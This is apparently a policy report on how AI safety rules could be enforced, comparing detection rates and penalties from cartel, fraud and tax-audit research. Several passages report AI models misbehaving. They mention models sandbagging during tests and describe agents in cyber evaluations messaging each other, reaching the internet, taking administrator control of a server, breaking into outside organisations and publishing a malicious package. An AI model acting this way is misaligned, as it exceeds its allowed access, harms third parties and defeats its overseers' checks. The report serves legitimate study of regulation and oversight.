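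Cartel members seem to confess less when they don't expect to be caught. In *The future of leniency programmes*, a note for the OECD, Lapenta (2023) reports that leniency applications in member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. The European Union had been finding about 80% of its cartel cases through leniency. Lapenta suggests that authorities may have come to rely on confessions and neglected their own detective work, which made silence safer. The law firm Linklaters makes the same point in *Leniency is back*. Other possible causes include private lawsuits for damages and the burden of applying in many countries at once. Applications partly recovered in 2022, rising from 201 to 248 across the countries in the OECD's figures.

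### Approval before release

All of these instruments still require the authority to find the breach. Approval before release shifts the burden to the developer, which can't release its model until it shows that the model meets the rules. If the authority's checklist includes a test on biological weapons, the authority will notice if the developer leaves out the result, and won't approve the model.

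Supporters argue that some harms cannot be reversed. A fine comes after the event and cannot undo an attack with a biological weapon, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. When a mistake could do irreversible harm, supporters would rather delay some safe models than release a single dangerous one.

ARI's blueprint would make breaches somewhat easier to see. Federal examiners would test models and check each developer's safety framework against minimum standards. If the examiners and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or release should stop until they resolved it. Senior officials could also halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The rules would cover models that a developer uses only internally, which would not be covered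 if the rules only required approval before public release.

The most obvious objection is delay. If a review took as long as the delay in the hidden evaluation example, every developer would lose about $50 million per release, including those that follow the rules, and customers would wait longer for new models. Developers also adjust their filters constantly. A regulator that had to approve every change would delay improvements, while one that approved only major changes could miss a filter that a company loosened gradually.

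Critics also doubt that regulators know enough. ARI concedes that developers have the deepest technical expertise. It thinks government can keep up in skill but probably not with the growing number of models and developers. Officials who depend on a developer to explain its tests may approve models too easily. Others may refuse too often, because they take the blame if a model they approved causes a disaster but hear little about the benefits people miss when a model is delayed.

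Developers can also exploit the way a regulator combines its tests. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study licences that a company can profit from only if its system does well enough on the regulator's tests. They prove that such a scheme can keep out every non-compliant company and admit every compliant one only if mixing failing systems always produces another failing system. Many checklists don't meet this condition. Suppose a model must score at least 80 for safety on both biology and hacking. One model scores 100 on biology and 70 on hacking, another scores the reverse, and both fail. A company that sends half of its users' requests to each model averages 85 on both tests and passes, although neither model has become safer. The regulator could close the loophole by requiring higher scores, but it would then refuse a single model that scores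 85 on both.

The hardest problem is that developers produce most of the evidence. A company with an alarming result could run the test again with weaker prompts and submit the less alarming score. Models may also underperform on purpose during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, keep their questions secret from the developer, and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. If auditors did this and also tested the model with its safeguards switched off, they would have a good chance of rediscovering the result the company hid. They still couldn't prove that the company had known about it, but a regulator wouldn't need that proof to decide whether to allow the release.

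## How often a breach would come to light

No one has measured the detection probability for AI safety breaches. The earlier figures of 2% for the hidden evaluation and 5% for the weakened safeguard are guesses, and measuring the real probabilities would require counting breaches that nobody found. Economists who study accounting fraud and price-fixing have the same problem and have developed indirect ways to estimate how much stays hidden. Their estimates of the detection rate are probably too high for AI, so they can serve as a rough ceiling. No one can calculate a rate from the AI cases that have become public, because no one knows how many others there were. Those cases are more useful for learning who noticed, and whether anyone would have noticed without the company's help.

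### Fraud after Arthur Andersen

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, including Enron. The Enron scandal broke that autumn and led to Andersen's collapse, and Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar frauds.

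Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Their rate of exposed fraud would then be the true rate for all companies, and a division gives the share that normal scrutiny detects:

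share detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The published totals imply that auditors exposed 7 cases of fraud among 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%), which were under heavy scrutiny, and 14 among 2,404 other companies (0.58%), which were under normal scrutiny. The detection rate under normal scrutiny was therefore about 29% of the rate under heavy scrutiny. This share varies with the kind of misconduct.

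| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Cases in which the US securities regulator acted | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not offences such as a secret price-fixing deal. Combining those rows gives their best estimate of the share of frauds detected, 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They conclude that about one in ten large listed companies commits securities fraud in an average year.

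The evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were ordinary companies. Before the collapse, they looked no more fraudulent than other companies on eight measures. Between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, misconduct came to light at statistically similar rates in both groups. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is much less likely to be true. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the real detection rate is below 33%. The fraud cases are also allegations that companies settled before a verdict, so the estimate is closer to the chance that somebody notices a fraud than to the chance that an authority proves one.

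An earlier paper by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), examined who exposed the frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played a larger role in exposing them than investors, auditors or the securities regulator. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward.

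### How long cartels last

Bryant and Eckard's *Price Fixing* (1991) estimates that a price-fixing cartel has at most a 13% to 17% chance of being indicted by American federal authorities in a given year. The estimate is based on how long cartels in Justice Department cases had lasted. In a simplified version of the calculation, where every surviving cartel has the same chance of being caught each year, an average life of six to eight years before indictment implies a yearly chance of roughly 13% to 17%.

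Court records contain only the cartels that were caught. Cartels that hide better may last much longer or never reach court, so the estimate is a maximum. Later work modelled how cartels form, collapse and get caught, to measure the bias from studying only discovered cartels. It found a modest bias and put the yearly chance that a cartel either collapses or is discovered at 17%. The chance of discovery alone must be lower if some cartels collapse without being discovered. Few researchers have attempted such estimates, according to *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, a study from the Spanish competition authority.

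The chance of detection also grows the longer a breach lasts. At 15% a year, a cartel that runs for five years has a 56% chance of getting caught. AI breaches may not last that long, because a developer can replace a model within months. Over six months, the same yearly rate gives a chance of only about 8%, just under the 8.3% needed for the EU's maximum fine to deter the $50 million breach. Someone could still discover a hidden evaluation later from old test logs, but only if they had a reason to open them.

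### Why AI breaches may be harder to find

If outsiders noticed hidden evaluations as often as they notice fraud, the earlier guesses for the chances of proof (0.8) and sanction (0.5) would give a detection probability of about 13%. A fine would then have to be about $380 million to deter the $50 million breach, and the EU could impose that much on the developer with a turnover of $20 billion. For the weakened safeguard, which is harder to prove, the same calculation gives a detection probability of 4% and a fine of about $1.2 billion.

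Some people are paid to find fraud at listed companies. The law requires outside auditors, and when a share price drops sharply, specialist lawyers file suits and search the company's reports for false statements. Cartels have customers who overpay and partners who may confess. But when an AI developer leaves a test result out of a document, nobody loses money, at least until someone misuses the model. The amount of attention seems to matter even among listed companies. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 29% of the kind of securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits comes to light at smaller companies, where lawyers have less to gain, compared with 47% at large ones.

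There are only a handful of frontier developers, and journalists, campaigners and rival researchers read what they publish. This attention could make a breach more likely to be noticed, but only if it leaves a public trace.

### Incidents with and without an alert victim

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own tests. OpenAI found the connection the next day, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July.

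Even if OpenAI had stayed silent, the break-in would have been public, and investigators would probably have traced it to OpenAI. Hugging Face's inquiry had already found the name of an OpenAI server, according to the technical report OpenAI later published.

Hugging Face could not have revealed the warning signs inside OpenAI. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began. Axios could report this in August (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026)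 because OpenAI had published it. A regulator deciding whether a developer had followed its safety framework would want to know what staff saw and how they responded.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of real organizations. The tests should have been sealed off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

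One of the Claude models had put a malicious package on a public software registry, where it ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour until the registry's security system automatically removed it. The package left a public trace, but nobody connected it to Anthropic. The incidents would very likely have stayed secret if Anthropic had not disclosed them, and Anthropic might never have looked for them if OpenAI had said nothing.

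Anthropic also didn't know about its own incidents for up to three months. Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and lower penalties for confession can't bring to light an incident that the company hasn't noticed. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Whether either company broke a safety rule is a separate question. The EU's AI Office has reportedly sent both companies requests for information about it (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

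One company's disclosure led to the discovery of three more incidents at a rival, so a regulator may go a long time without learning of any breach and then learn of several at once. A steady 5% chance of detecting each breach is therefore a simplification, and the true chance may be close to zero in most months and much higher after a scandal.

### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees have exposed many corporate frauds, so they are an obvious source of reports about AI safety breaches too. Whether they come forward depends partly on how they expect their employer to react.

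Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher who has been talking to an outside evaluator. The developer says it fired the researcher for mishandling confidential material, but the researcher says it was for criticizing the developer's safety work.

Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right, and neither would prove that the developer had broken a safety rule. The effect on detection depends on which account the remaining staff believe. Those who believe the company may just take more care with confidential material, but some of those who believe their former colleague will keep quiet about things an evaluator ought to hear.

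Outside evaluators with deep access can see records that the public can't. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research assess how its models had behaved, and Anthropic began talks with METR about a review with access to all the transcripts. But the companies chose to involve these evaluators, and only after finding the incidents themselves.

### Broken commitments in plain sight

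Some apparent breaches need no insider, because anyone can compare what a company promised with what it published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out several of them from 2025 and 2026:

- In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
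- In February 2026 Google released an update that more than doubled an earlier Gemini 3 model's score on a reasoning test, from 31.1% to 84.6%. Its framework promised new evaluations after a material improvement. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further ones.
- Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law. In February 2026 it dropped a voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

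In the Anthropic case, the company changed a commitment openly, which is not a breach. The other two cases came to light because the companies published both a test score and a framework for interpreting it. If xAI had not published its score, outsiders could still have run the honesty test on the released model. In Google's case, users could see the jump in performance, but only Google knew which safety evaluations it had run.

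Gallagher advocates stricter rules and picks out failures, so the list can't show what share of commitments developers keep. An outside count also couldn't include promises about internal conduct. Gallagher notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found few external assessments of whether companies comply with them.

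### When everyone notices and nobody can prove it

The best-documented dispute under California's law concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

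The evidence came from OpenAI's own *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In it, the company described its safeguards and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but was treating it as High to be cautious. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, the requirement would not have applied, and outsiders would have had nothing to compare with the framework. By being cautious and fairly open, the company exposed itself to an accusation that a less open one would have avoided. This gives companies a reason to choose lower ratings, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, has written of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lack dangerous capabilities.

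The argument depends on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the safeguards that OpenAI must apply to models with High cybersecurity capability. These include protections "for large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions. The column sets no further condition, and the Midas Project reads it literally.

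OpenAI bases its reading on the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. There, the danger that a model will get around OpenAI's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI says the extra safeguards are needed only when a model has both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. It concedes that its wording was "ambiguous" and promises to clarify it.

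Another table in the framework gives each side some support. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category, which supports OpenAI's view that the combination is what matters. But if that table already covers the combination, the cybersecurity row hardly needed to repeat it, which supports the Midas Project's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary from 2025, said that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. It read the text much as the Midas Project later did, and its "probably" shows there was doubt about the meaning long before anyone had a stake in the answer.

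Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project replies that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. A court might therefore have to interpret the framework and then decide whether the model was autonomous without an accepted test.

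In the earlier formula, the chance of noticing was 1 in this case. With the earlier guesses of 0.25 for proof under vague wording and 0.5 for a sanction, the detection probability is still only 12.5%, so deterring a $50 million breach would take a fine of more than $400 million. Better inspection can't raise that probability, since everybody already knows what OpenAI did. Clearer wording could raise it, but the developer writes the framework and gains from leaving it vague.

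The same difficulty arose after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of any model that reaches "Critical" capability in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several safety advocates argued that the models behind the attack had reached that level, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but noted that one version of the threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the attack met that test. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about it. In August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI itself announced that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold, and it paused some of its internal work on the model. Because OpenAI announced this itself,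 outsiders did not have to prove that Astra had reached the threshold.

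## What tax audits and penalties do to compliance

Tax offices know more about hidden breaches than most regulators do, because they audit some people at random. Economists can use these random audits to estimate how much evasion by ordinary taxpayers normally goes unnoticed, whereas targeted audits show whether officials were right to be suspicious. Economists can also see what people do in the years after an audit.

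### Why so many people pay

In the UK between 1998 and 2009, a person who filed an income tax return had about a 2.8% chance of a targeted audit each year and a 0.04% chance of a random one (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019, *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*). The maximum penalty equalled the unpaid tax, so someone who hid £1 of tax would owe at most £2 if an auditor found it. The expected cost of hiding that £1 was less than 6 pence.

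*The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was auditing about 1% of individual filers a year, and that taxpayers still paid about 85% of what they owed on time between 2014 and 2016. The Allingham–Sandmo model predicts that nearly everyone will evade tax when the odds of an audit are that low. The UK also collects most of the tax it is owed, missing only about 6.5%.

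Sandmo suggested that people comply with tax law because they overestimate the chance of an audit, feel guilty about evading, or have employers who report their wages. If employers' reports are the main reason, tax compliance gives little reason to accept low detection rates in frontier AI.

### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax office on a random sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed tax returns. The tax office thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Before the next year's audits, it wrote to randomly chosen employees in both halves. It told some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. A comparison group received no letter.

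Employers, banks and other third parties reported about 95% of all income to the Danish tax office, and people hid almost none of it. People hid much more of the income that no third party reported. Advani and colleagues compared the Danish results with their own from random audits in the UK, where only about a third of taxpayers have to file a return.

| Kind of income | Share of income hidden, Denmark | Share of income hidden, UK | Share of recipients misreporting, Denmark | Share of recipients misreporting, UK |
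|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |

The Danish audits and threatening letters also led people to declare more self-reported income, and the threat of a certain audit had a larger effect than the threat of a possible one. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the income that third parties reported, which is harder to hide.

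Opportunity therefore explains much of the puzzle. Having income that nobody else reported predicted evasion in Denmark much better than marital status or church membership did. But more than half of the self-employed Danes had reported correctly, as far as the auditors could tell, so fear or conscience must also have restrained some of them. Auditors miss things, especially cash, so the true evasion figures for self-employment are probably higher.

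In the UK results, third-party reports predicted how much tax people evaded but not whether they evaded any, so a report from an employer or bank may limit the size of a breach without preventing it.

American figures show the same pattern on a larger scale. Between 2014 and 2016, people failed to report about 1% of wages and salaries, but about 55% of income for which the IRS had little or no outside information, according to *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* by the budget group CRFB. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* reports that the IRS projected $381 billion in underreported individual income tax for 2022, including $179 billion from this poorly documented income. The projection assumes that people still behave as they did in earlier audits.

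Third-party reporting only partly explains why people report their wages honestly. Employers also withhold tax before employees receive any money, and the IRS finds that compliance is higher with third-party reporting and higher still when tax is also withheld.

### The years after an audit

Over eleven years, the UK tax office chose about 53,400 people at random for an audit and carried out about two-thirds of those audits. Advani and colleagues compared the people it chose with others it could have chosen, and adjusted for the audits that never happened. About 36% of the people audited had underpaid, by £2,314 on average, so the average audit brought in about £830. Over the next five years, the people audited reported an average of £1,230 more in tax each. In the published version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60% to 65% of the revenue from audits to this change in reporting.

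After the audits, only people whose returns had contained errors reported more tax than before. They did so whether or not they had to pay a penalty, which suggests that getting caught mattered more than the fine.

Advani and colleagues found that the effect of an audit faded within a few years for self-employment income and dividends, but was still at 80% of its peak after six years for pension income. If audits worked by making people expect a heavier penalty, the effect should be permanent. If they worked by making people expect another audit, it should fade equally fast for every kind of income. Advani and colleagues instead explain the pattern by the information an audit gives the tax office. Once officials know the size of someone's pension, they can tell if next year's figure is too low, but this is harder to tell for a plumber's profits, which might really have fallen by half.

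The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Among people with two kinds of income, the effect faded more slowly for the steadier kind in eight of ten comparisons. Advani and colleagues calculate that this would happen by chance 5.5% of the time, but their calculation treats the ten comparisons as independent when they involve only five kinds of income. If the order in which the effect faded across the five kinds were random, at least eight comparisons would show slower fading for the steadier kind about 12% of the time.

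If the explanation is right, what an AI auditor learns may go out of date quickly, because developers replace their models within months and change their tests as the models improve. In this respect, their records are more like profits from self-employment, which vary from year to year, than like a pension, which is stable. An auditor who knows which biology tests a developer ran this year can ask for the same tests next year, but the developer may have changed them by then.

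DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, studied random audits of American individuals from 2006 to 2009. They found that tax payments rose substantially after an audit, but the effect was short-lived where no third party reported the income. In a draft by DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), reported wages rose by only 0.45% after an audit, but the increase lasted. Reported income from sole proprietors' businesses rose by 7.51% and then fell back.

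An audit's effect also depends on whether the breach was deliberate. *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions* (Christiansen, 2024) used more than 17,000 randomly audited Danish tax returns. The auditors had recorded how willing each taxpayer seemed to comply. Self-employed people who had made honest mistakes complied better in later years. Deliberate evaders did not improve, according to a summary in *Tax Audits* from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation. Auditors can misjudge intentions, but the result suggests that an audit would do more to improve the later compliance of an engineer who loosened a filter without checking what the company had publicly promised than that of managers who hid an evaluation.

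### Audits that miss the breach

An audit can also teach someone that evasion is safe. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, followed 2,453 self-employed Americans whom the IRS had audited on their 2007 returns, and matched them with similar people it hadn't audited. After one year, the audited group as a whole reported about 10% more taxable income than the comparison group. That average conceals two opposite reactions:

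| Result of the audit | Reported income one year later | Reported income three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax to pay | 64% higher | 44% higher |
| No extra tax to pay | 15% lower | 21% lower |

In the UK, by contrast, people whose returns the auditors found correct did not change their reporting. The difference may come from how each tax office chose whom to audit. The IRS picked people it considered likely evaders, so the group with no extra tax to pay probably included more people whose evasion the auditors had missed. Honest people may also have resented the audit, as Beer and colleagues suggest. And because the IRS didn't choose its targets at random, the matched comparison group may have differed from them in ways the data don't show. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* found no increase in compliance in Italy after audits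 that led to no extra assessment.

A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence that missed evasion affects later compliance. Kasper and Alm (2022), in *Audits, audit effectiveness, and post-audit tax compliance*, varied how much of a participant's undeclared income an audit found. Effective audits increased compliance afterwards, and ineffective ones reduced it.

The same could happen with annual audits of frontier developers. Suppose a developer accidentally leaves an alarming test result out of its documents. It thinks its auditor is equally likely to be a good one that finds 80% of such omissions or a poor one that finds 10%, so it estimates a 45% chance of discovery. Using the earlier guesses that a discovered violation has an 80% chance of being proved and a proved one has a 50% chance of being sanctioned, the chance of a fine is 18%. That is well above the 8.3% needed for the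 EU's maximum fine of $600 million to deter a breach worth $50 million.

If the auditor then misses the omission, the developer has reason to think the auditor is poor, and its estimate of the chance of a fine falls to about 9%. After a second miss, the estimate falls to about 5%, and deliberately hiding the next bad result becomes profitable. A developer with nothing to hide learns nothing about the auditor's quality from passing, because either a good or a poor auditor would have passed it.

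Thorough audits cost more, which tempts tax authorities to do cheaper ones. In the United States, a face-to-face audit costs $6,418 on average and an audit by mail costs $564. By 2023, the IRS was doing about 85% of its audits of individuals by mail. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared the two types of audit in a sample of about 380,000 self-employed people. They separated audits that began before the person filed the next year's return from those that began afterwards.

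Early face-to-face audits raised reported tax by an average of 42% over two years, and later ones raised it by about 21%. Early mail audits reduced reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, while later ones increased it by 26% in the first year they could affect. Beer and colleagues can't explain why timing matters so much for mail audits, so the results don't show that mail audits are always weak. But many people don't realize that a letter from the IRS is an audit, and 40% never answer. A formal request from the EU's AI Office is harder to ignore, though it also relies on the company to find and send the evidence.

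In many laboratory experiments, people evade more right after any audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after the First World War soldiers who hid in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?* (Kasper and Alm, 2021) tests several explanations, including that people misjudge the chance of another audit and that they want to win back what the first one cost them.

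The effect may be partly due to the laboratory setting. Participants usually know the audit rate from the start, so they learn nothing about it from being audited. Advani and colleagues did not find the effect among UK taxpayers, and they cite an experiment with real taxpayers instead of students that did not find it either.

### Large companies after an audit

Companies may have better reason than individuals to expect a gap before their next audit. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations gradually became more aggressive about reducing their tax for a few years after an audit, and then cut back sharply. This is consistent with companies expecting that auditors won't return soon, then growing more cautious as the next audit approaches. The study measured aggressiveness by how little tax a company paid relative to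 its income, which captures legal tax avoidance as well as evasion.

Other countries' results are more encouraging. Finland's economic research institute, VATT, found that firms reported over 10% more profit after an audit and that the effect lasted about five years. *Do tax audits have a dynamic impact?* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2024) found that comprehensive audits in Rwanda raised reported income and tax for three years, but narrow audits did not have the same effect. *Firms Response to Tax Enforcement through Audits* found that the effect in Chile lasted only about a year and was concentrated among the smallest firms. None of these firms is much like a frontier developer, though the American corporations are probably the closest match.

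Companies also try to avoid audits. In 2004 the IRS widened the gap between its audit rates for corporations with at least $10 million in assets and those just below that threshold, from 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, found that corporations near the threshold then reported about $500,000 less in assets, enough to keep many of them below it. These corporations also faced a new disclosure form that year, but a different class of corporation that later had to file the form did not cluster just below the threshold, so the first group was probably trying to avoid audits rather than the form.

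The American AI laws also have thresholds. A leading developer can't easily keep its annual revenue below $500 million, but a smaller one could stop training a model just short of 10²⁶ operations. The corporations below the IRS's line didn't seem to take more aggressive tax positions than others, so a developer that avoids a threshold isn't necessarily hiding anything.

### Threatening letters

Tax offices can test the effect of threatening an audit by sending letters to randomly chosen people, which costs less than auditing them. In 1995, Minnesota warned 1,724 taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) found that low- and middle-income recipients then reported more tax than a comparison group, especially if they had income that was easy to hide.

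High-income taxpayers who got the letter reported less. The high-income group was small, so the result might not hold elsewhere. But Slemrod and colleagues plausibly suggest that wealthy people and their advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and the tax return as an opening bid. If an auditor will probably find some but not all of what they are hiding, a low first figure leaves more room to settle.

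In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) studied letters from Uruguay's tax office to more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms. Adding facts about audit rates and penalties to a standard letter raised the firms' tax payments by about 6%. Firms paid more even though many had greatly overestimated the chance of an audit and the facts lowered their estimates. The tax office told some firms that they faced a 25% chance of an audit and others a 50% chance, and the higher figure made no clear difference. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked like a scarecrow, by frightening firms rather than changing their calculations.

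This helps explain why people pay tax despite low audit rates, but it is a weak basis for AI regulation because it depends on people not looking closely at enforcement. Frontier developers employ lawyers who would read the statute, note the $1 million cap and ask how many cases the Attorney General has brought.

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments. A simple reminder raised the share of people who complied by 2.7 percentage points, from about a quarter. Compared with a reminder, appeals to fairness or civic duty raised compliance by a further 1.4 points, and warnings about audits and penalties by a further 3.2. The effects often didn't last, and the true averages may be smaller because researchers seem more likely to publish favourable results. Most of these people had fallen behind on their taxes and knew that the tax office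 could see it, whereas a developer hiding an evaluation has no such reminder that a regulator can see what it does.

### From tax returns to safety tests

Tax offices use thousands of random audits to learn which returns look suspicious, and average effects are useful to them because unusual reactions cancel out. A regulator of five or six frontier developers has too few cases to build a risk score, and the one company that reacts badly may be the one with the most dangerous model. But the regulator can probably audit every developer every year. How much each audit finds then matters more than how often audits happen, so the studies of missed evasion are more relevant than those of audit rates.

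Professional advice probably weakens the effect of threats. DeBacker and colleagues found that sophisticated individuals responded less to audits, which fits the results from Minnesota and from American corporations. However, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2024), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, found that audits brought in at least three times as much revenue later as at first, and that the effect was fairly similar for rich and poor. Wealthy people have good advisers, so advice alone doesn't remove the effect of an audit. Advice may matter more when a company has only received a threat than when an auditor has already seen its books.

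Tax law is complicated, but a return ends in a number that an auditor can recalculate. Only about 2% of the Americans whom the IRS audits contest the result. A safety framework can be much harder to check, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Vague rules make it easier for a company to defend a doubtful position, as corporations do with their taxes. They also cause honest companies to make mistakes, and the Danish evidence suggests that audits are good at correcting them. An early audit that settled what "appropriate" filtering means could improve compliance even without a fine.

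The lack of third-party reports is the biggest obstacle to applying the tax evidence to AI. A developer's internal tests are like income that only the taxpayer reports, and Americans fail to report more than half of the income that is subject to little or no third-party reporting. The rate for AI companies could differ, since their staff may care more about preventing a biological attack than sole proprietors care about paying tax. But a regulator still can't cite the high overall rate of tax compliance as evidence that a few audits and modest fines will be enough. Compulsory logs of every capability evaluation would make developers more like wage earners, provided that someone outside the company could check that the logs were complete.

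Finally, taxpayers can repay what they owe, with interest. A tax office can tolerate evasion by a third of filers as long as it eventually collects most of the money, and audits that raise reported tax by 10% are a success. A safety regulator cares about the breaches that remain, since one of them could contribute to a catastrophe that no payment would reverse. It also has less time. In the UK, random audits ended an average of 14 months after the return was filed. By then, a frontier developer may have replaced the model whose test results it hid.

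## Whether rising penalties work better than equal ones

The tax studies measure how an audit affects later reporting, but they don't compare rising penalties with equal ones. That comparison requires either a laboratory, where researchers can set the penalties, or an industry whose regulator already escalates them. Air pollution control in the United States is the best-studied case.

### Harrington's model in the laboratory

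Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's two-group model on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student played a firm and chose 61 times, for real money, whether to comply or violate. Each run of the game had a 90% chance of continuing for another period, so students had a reason to consider later periods. Between runs, the researchers changed the cost of complying and the chance that a firm would leave the strict group after passing an inspection.

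Leverage should have worked when complying cost 200 and the chance of leaving was 90%. In the model, firms then never comply in the lenient group and always comply in the strict one. The students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one. In a similar experiment by Clark and colleagues, the rates were 12% and 75%.

These gaps overstate leverage, because the strict group also had a much higher expected fine. A cleaner test holds fines and inspections constant and changes only the chance of leaving the strict group.

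| Cost of complying | Strict-group compliance, 10% chance of leaving | Strict-group compliance, 90% chance of leaving | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 82% | 100% in both |
| 200 | 51% | 63% | 0%, then 100% |
| 375 | 19% | 36% | 0% in both |

A better chance of leaving raised compliance by 12 percentage points at a cost of 200, where the model predicted a rise of 100 points. The effect grew to 18 points in the later runs, once students had some practice. It also appeared at a cost of 375, where the model predicted no effect. Leverage is therefore real, but it was much weaker in this experiment than in theory.

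Cason and Gangadharan explain the difference with a model of imperfect choice. People pick the more profitable strategy more often, but not every time, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. If strategy i has a total payoff of Uᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

exp(Uᵢ/μ) ÷ sum of exp(Uⱼ/μ) over all strategies j

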